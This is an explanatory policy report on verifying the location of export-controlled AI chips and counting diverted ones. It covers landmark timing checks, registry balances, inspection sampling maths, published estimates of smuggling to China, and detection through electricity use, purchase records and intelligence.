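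This reply deals with the fear of a kill switch, but new software can still have flaws. Lava's researchers, for example, found that some servers running monitoring software were exposing GPU identifiers to the internet. A location check should therefore accept challenges only from approved landmarks and do nothing except sign them. For military sites and data centres with no internet connection, the regulator could use physical audits instead.

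A landmark network would also raise privacy concerns because it would map its customers' data centres. A timing check doesn't read the data on the chip, and its results are much less precise than GPS. The regulator could reduce the exposure further by keeping only a yes or no answer for each chip. Nvidia would still learn a lot from Fleet Intelligence, which also collects information about the customer's equipment.

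The Chinese government suspects Nvidia of building backdoors, which Nvidia denies, and that suspicion extends to location checks, according to TRT World. Open-source software helps because outsiders can inspect the agent. But they can't inspect the underlying firmware and hardware in the same way, so open-source software is unlikely to satisfy a suspicious government.

Chip companies worry that buyers with similar doubts will choose Chinese products. Transformer reported that in July 2025 industry groups asked Congress to study whether location checks were feasible before requiring them. Supporters respond that better checks could lead to more exports, because the government would have less reason to restrict sales to whole countries. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells servers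 in Malaysia, called the new American rules "another hurdle" but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. The effect on sales probably depends on whether governments offer buyers faster licences in return for accepting the checks.

### A permitted place and a forbidden user

Even a perfect location check can't identify who is using a chip. Chip 0417 could answer a landmark's message from Penang in three milliseconds while a company in Shenzhen rents it over the internet. The customer's work travels separately from the landmark's message, so the customer's distance doesn't affect the timing.

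The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model. Senator Tim Scott raised the same problem at Huang's hearing, citing reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

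The American remote-access rule therefore relies on customer records instead of chip locations. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors could also examine how much computing power a cloud company provides each customer. Suppose a data centre in Penang has 1,000 chips and its records show customers renting 600. An auditor could ask what the other 400 are doing and compare the answer with electricity use and payments. If a shell company rents them under a false name, the auditor will have to find out who owns that company, because the chips' signals can't show this.

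## Counting the chips that remain unaccounted for

A regulator that can't follow every chip can still work out how many it has lost track of. It starts with the factory's list of chips and removes every chip for which it has an inspection, a signed answer or a document.

### The balance

A chip is unaccounted for if a factory made it and nobody has verified it with a holder or documented it as in transit or retired. The number of such chips is:

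unaccounted for = made − verified with a holder − in transit − retired

Suppose factories have made 1,000,000 chips. Inspections and location checks have verified 900,000 of them with their holders, shipping papers cover 30,000, and there is proof that 20,000 were scrapped. (These numbers are invented.) Then:

1,000,000 − 900,000 − 30,000 − 20,000 = 50,000

The number of chips unaccounted for depends on how old a verification can be. If 100,000 of the verifications are more than six months old and the regulator stops accepting them, the number rises to 150,000, although no chip has moved. The regulator should therefore state the age limit whenever it reports the number.

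Chips in transit need a time limit too, or a smuggler could leave them in that category for years. The regulator can also compare the number of chips in transit with sales. If makers ship 2,000 chips a day and delivery takes 15 days on average, about 30,000 chips should be in transit at any time. If the papers cover 60,000 and sales haven't grown, either deliveries have slowed or some of those shipments will never arrive.

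Subtracting individual identifiers is safer than subtracting totals. If inspectors report only how many chips they saw, a company can move 1,000 chips from one site to another between two visits, and the inspectors will count them twice. The number of chips unaccounted for would then be 1,000 too low, enough to hide 1,000 missing chips.

The balance omits chips that the factory never listed. If an employee recorded 20,000 working chips as rejects and took them, the calculation would still give 50,000.

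### What the remainder contains

Smugglers may have taken only some of the chips in a remainder of 50,000. The remainder might consist of 20,000 chips that are broken or switched off, 16,000 at military and other disconnected sites that nobody has visited yet, 4,000 with a mistake in their records, and 10,000 that somebody diverted. The regulator sees only the total at first. It has to visit the disconnected sites, examine the broken chips and correct the records before it knows how many were diverted.

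Even careful researchers can make large clerical errors when counting chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes one in Epoch's estimates of who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other", which inflated the total by about 5 per cent, or around 1 million H100-equivalents (a unit of computing capacity in which a faster chip counts as more than one H100). That is more than Epoch's median estimate of all the computing capacity smuggled to China by the end of 2025. A registry of individual chips should be more accurate, since Epoch works from public information, but a small percentage error in a large total can still exceed the smuggling the regulator is looking for.

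The remainder can also be too small. A diverted chip with a forged scrap certificate counts as retired, and one replaced by a convincing dummy counts as verified. The 10,000 diverted chips in the example don't include any that smugglers concealed in these ways.

The regulator can learn more by counting the unaccounted-for chips separately for each holder of record. If nearly every company has about 5 per cent of its chips unaccounted for, ordinary faults are a likely explanation. A distributor that can't account for 1,500 of its 2,000 chips needs a visit.

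### From records to chips, and from chips to records

Financial auditors have a similar problem with goods in a warehouse. According to the standard in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, an auditor can trace some items from the company's count records to the physical stock, and others from the stock to the records.

An inspector can test whether log entries are true by choosing entries and asking to see the chips they describe. For example, the inspector picks chip 0417 from the log, travels to the declared address in Penang and asks distributor B to show it. If B can't, the entry is wrong or out of date. Checking more chips this way will never reveal one that has no entry, because the inspector asks only for chips in the log.

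Inspectors can test whether the log is missing anything by checking physical chips against it. An inspector opens a rack, reads a chip's identifier and looks it up. If the chip has no entry, or the log names a different holder, somebody failed to report a transfer. McGraw Hill's *Willis & Adams International*, a case for auditing students, calls this a "floor to sheet" test.

After finding the 20 chips on their list, an inspector on site can choose 20 more from racks that the company didn't offer to open, and check whether the log includes them. But an inspector who visits only addresses in the log will never enter a data centre that isn't in it. To test the whole log for omissions, the regulator needs chips that it found in some other way.

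### Tracing a chip that turns up in China

A restricted chip found in China or on a resale market provides such a test. Investigators read its identifier, find the last holder of record and ask what happened to the chip. This gives them a starting point, though the holder may be a shell company or the victim of a theft.

Investigators may not need physical access to a chip. Lava's scan of exposed monitoring software found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at internet addresses in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). If a log had linked the chips' identifiers to their holders, BIS could have looked up who bought each one the same day.

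Lava warned that a proxy could make hardware elsewhere appear to be in China, and that its finding doesn't establish an export violation. A log would also help settle where the hardware is. If the log listed the chips in Johor, an inspector could go there and ask to see them.

Investigators could also use the smuggled chips they find to estimate how good the log is. Suppose they identify 50 smuggled chips in China. Five are not on the factory's list, 15 passed verification in the past six months, and the other 30 were already counted as unaccounted for. This would suggest that about 10% of smuggled chips were never listed and about 30% got past the checks. These percentages would be rough, because chips with careless owners are easier to find.

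### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't examine every chip, so they take a random sample. If d chips are missing out of N, a single random check fails to find a missing one with probability 1 − d/N. For n checks, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is approximately:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − d/N)<sup>n</sup>

With 10,000 chips, of which 100 are missing, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 per cent.

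If only ten are missing, the formula gives about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. The real number is about 2,600, because inspectors don't check the same chip twice, and each chip they find leaves fewer places for the missing ones. The exact formula, for sampling without replacement, is:

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b chips from a. If only one chip were missing, the inspectors would have to check 9,500 of the 10,000.

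Sampling is therefore good at detecting large losses but poor at detecting small ones. The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of chips missing. About 300 checks are enough to detect a 1 per cent loss, whether the stock is 10,000 chips or ten million.

If all 300 chips are present, the inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 100 are missing from the stock, but they can't conclude that none are. If three of the 300 are absent, the best estimate is that 1 per cent of the stock is missing, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent, or roughly 20 to 290 chips.

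The inspectors also have to spread their checks across sites, which is expensive. Suppose the 10,000 chips are in 20 data centres of 500 each, and all 100 missing chips are from one of them. A team that checks 100 chips at each of three random sites has only a 15 per cent chance of visiting the site with the missing chips. Checking 15 chips at every site takes the same 300 checks and gives about a 97 per cent chance of finding that at least one chip is missing.

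#### Substitutes that pass

These calculations assume that an inspector always recognises a missing chip. If the holder has put a substitute in its place, and the substitute passes inspection with probability s, the formula becomes:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − d(1 − s)/N)<sup>n</sup>

The table gives the results for 10,000 chips, of which 100 have been replaced.

| Chance that a substitute passes | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks needed for 95 per cent |
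|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 per cent | About 300 |
| 50 per cent | 78 per cent | About 600 |
| 90 per cent | 26 per cent | About 3,000 |
| 100 per cent | 0 | No number is enough |

In the last row, the holder has moved genuine labels onto dummies, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, and the inspector reads only the labels. Every dummy passes, so the inspector could check all 10,000 chips and still find nothing wrong.

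Reading more labels adds little if the team tests only a few of the chips more thoroughly. If 1 per cent of the chips are dummies, and a team reads 300 labels but switches on only 50 of the chips to obtain signed responses, its chance of finding a dummy is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39 per cent. The other 250 label checks don't raise that chance. Shavit proposes that inspectors confirm the serial number burned into the chip and then look for physical tampering, arguing that most attacks on the hardware leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide.

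### How long a loss stays hidden

The interval between checks determines how long a smuggler has before anyone notices. If inspectors make 50 good random checks a month on the same 10,000 chips, and 100 chips are missing, they have a 39 per cent chance each month of discovering the loss. On average, a loss of 100 chips stays hidden for about two and a half months, a loss of ten for about 20 months, and a loss of one for nearly 17 years.

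Inspectors could shorten the longest wait between checks of the same chip by checking every chip in turn. But then the holder would know that a chip inspected last week would not be checked again soon, and could sell it without being caught right away.

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that a registry of a million chips would need about 500 checks a year. About 230 checks are enough for 90 per cent confidence that fewer than 10,000 chips are missing, but the target applies to every six-month period, so BIS would have to draw the sample twice a year. The threshold is as high as 10,000 because a large AI cluster needs many thousands of chips. A stock of ten million would need about 5,000 checks a year, since 10,000 chips would be a smaller share of it.

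In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Aarne and Grunewald propose a stricter standard of a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of any randomly chosen chip within six months. They estimate that this would take about 70 inspections a month for every million chips. So few are enough because each visit covers a whole site and auditors visit sites with more chips more often. At each site, the auditor counts the servers, then examines a small random selection more closely. The count would include any dummy servers, so the result depends heavily on the closer examination.

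Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year. BIS carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all the goods it controls, and a member of Congress said at a hearing that it had only 11 officers doing them abroad, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. For ten million chips, the stricter standard would require more than five times as many visits as BIS now makes for all controlled goods.

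Aarne and Grunewald propose that importers hire private, BIS-accredited auditors, at a cost of about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' purchase price. The importer would choose and pay the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to inspect less thoroughly. BIS would approve each audit plan and could penalise an auditor that didn't follow it. It would also be sensible for BIS to repeat a few of the inspections itself, without telling the auditor which ones.

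Even frequent inspections may come too late to stop a fast operation. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of Super Micro's servers went to China in about three weeks. Monthly checks might have exposed the loss in time to prevent further deliveries, but they wouldn't have brought those servers back.

### Epoch's estimate of smuggling

There is no public registry from which to calculate the balance for real chips, so researchers estimate smuggling from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity. It corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips, because many were newer models that each count as more than one H100. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers rent.

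Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated smuggling separately at each point.

The first estimate begins with a list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then scaled the result up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, and got a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

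The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For 2025, it used a wider range for the number of sellers and allowed for much larger sales while the United States was blocking Nvidia's H20 chip between April and July. It then added chips that buyers obtain without going through these sellers, which it thinks are about 18 per cent of the total. This gave a median of about 700,000 chips.

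Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with random values from each range and averaged the results, giving more weight to the first method.

#### Weaknesses of the estimate

The estimated total depends most on the detection rate, for which there is little evidence. If 150,000 diverted chips had been detected, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply a total of 187,500, and a rate of 10 per cent would imply 1.5 million. Epoch based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from the rate for smuggling. It also gives the range inconsistently, as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

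Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. One is the Super Micro case, for which Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. The only amount the indictment gives is $510 million, for spring 2025, although it also alleges that "most" of the servers went to China.

The other is Megaspeed, for which Epoch calculates the same kind of balance on a smaller scale. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves 50,000 unaccounted for. This subtraction doesn't account for chips in transit, in storage or retired. Megaspeed denies diverting any chips, and Epoch allows for this by assuming that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 reached China.

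The estimate from sales has a different problem, which is its wide range. Multiplying the lowest number of sellers by the lowest sales per seller gives about 8,000 chips a year, while multiplying the highest numbers gives 1.8 million. The method may also count some chips twice if brokers sell to each other.

The two methods give similar medians, which is somewhat reassuring, but they share several cases and both depend on what journalists could find. Averaging them narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the published range.

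### Rival estimates

Epoch borrowed much of its sales method from Grunewald and Fist, who had made an estimate for 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, used their figure as the starting point for an estimate for 2025. The three estimates are close, but they are not independent.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, assumes that smugglers will take 4 per cent of the chips that American companies planned to make in 2026, or 276,000 chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). The institute uses this figure to compare policies, and it adds no new evidence about smuggling.

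The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia hardware reaching China, but it doesn't say how many chips that is. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* divides the 1.5 gigawatts by the power rating of a single chip and gets 1.5 million chips if all of them are B200s, or about 2.1 million if they are H200s. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole servers, at 14 kilowatts for eight chips, the total falls to about 860,000.

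| Source | Period | Chips smuggled to China |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | About 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) |
| Zakaria | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 276,000 (assumed) |
| SemiAnalysis | "Recent years" | Roughly 0.9 to 2.1 million, depending on the conversion |

Nvidia calls smuggling a "nonfactor". The Vanguard USA quotes a spokesperson as saying the diversion found in recent court cases was less than half of one per cent. Court cases include only detected and prosecuted smuggling, so this percentage can't serve as an estimate of the total.

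### Finding chips outside the registry

A regulator needs other evidence to find chips that were never on the factory's list, or listed chips at secret sites. The main possibilities are electricity use, purchase records and intelligence.

#### Electricity

Large groups of chips are hard to hide from a power company. A server with eight chips draws 14 kilowatts, so a cluster of 10,000 chips draws 17.5 megawatts before cooling. The regulator can look for data centres that use this much power but have no registered chips, and for those that use more power than their registered chips need. If a site has registered 4,000 chips and its servers draw 14 megawatts, it could be running about 8,000.

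An electricity meter can't show which chips are using the power, though. In Malaysia, the extra power might go to ordinary servers, and in China it might go to Huawei's chips or to Nvidia chips that the buyer imported lawfully. A hundred chips spread over several offices would attract no attention, and chips stored in a warehouse use no power. Baker and colleagues suggest putting power sensors inside data centres, which would be more precise but would work only for data centres that are already known. They regard satellite images as a less robust supplement.

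#### Purchase and loan records

Documents can list a buyer, a chip model and sometimes a price. C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

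At $30,000 each, the chips in both groups would number about 500, or 0.1% of Epoch's median. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. Such a search misses chips that a smuggler declares as "computer parts". But investigators can use the records to decide which shipments to investigate. The records for some valuable shipments listed no weight or insurance cost and had suspiciously round prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

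Buyers may be more truthful with their banks, since they have to disclose a server to borrow against it. GSMinfo's *У Китаї знайшли заборонені сервери NVIDIA Blackwell, попри експортні обмеження США*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that the rack of 72 restricted chips in Shanghai appeared in financial documents as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). The documents didn't show how the rack had reached China.

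#### Intelligence and informants

Spies, intercepted messages and informants can reveal a site that uses little power and leaves no public documents. They may also identify who arranged the purchase, which can't be learned from a meter reading. Baker and colleagues point out that a country can gather intelligence without the other side's cooperation, while whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff need no new technology. These methods are less useful when few people know the secret, or when those people are loyal or practised at lying.

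Intelligence is also hard for outsiders to check. A government that learns of a hidden data centre from an intercepted call may not want to reveal how it knows, and a rival government may accuse it of inventing the story. If the two have agreed to allow inspections, the first only has to give the address. Inspectors can then go there, read the chips' identifiers and look them up in the log.
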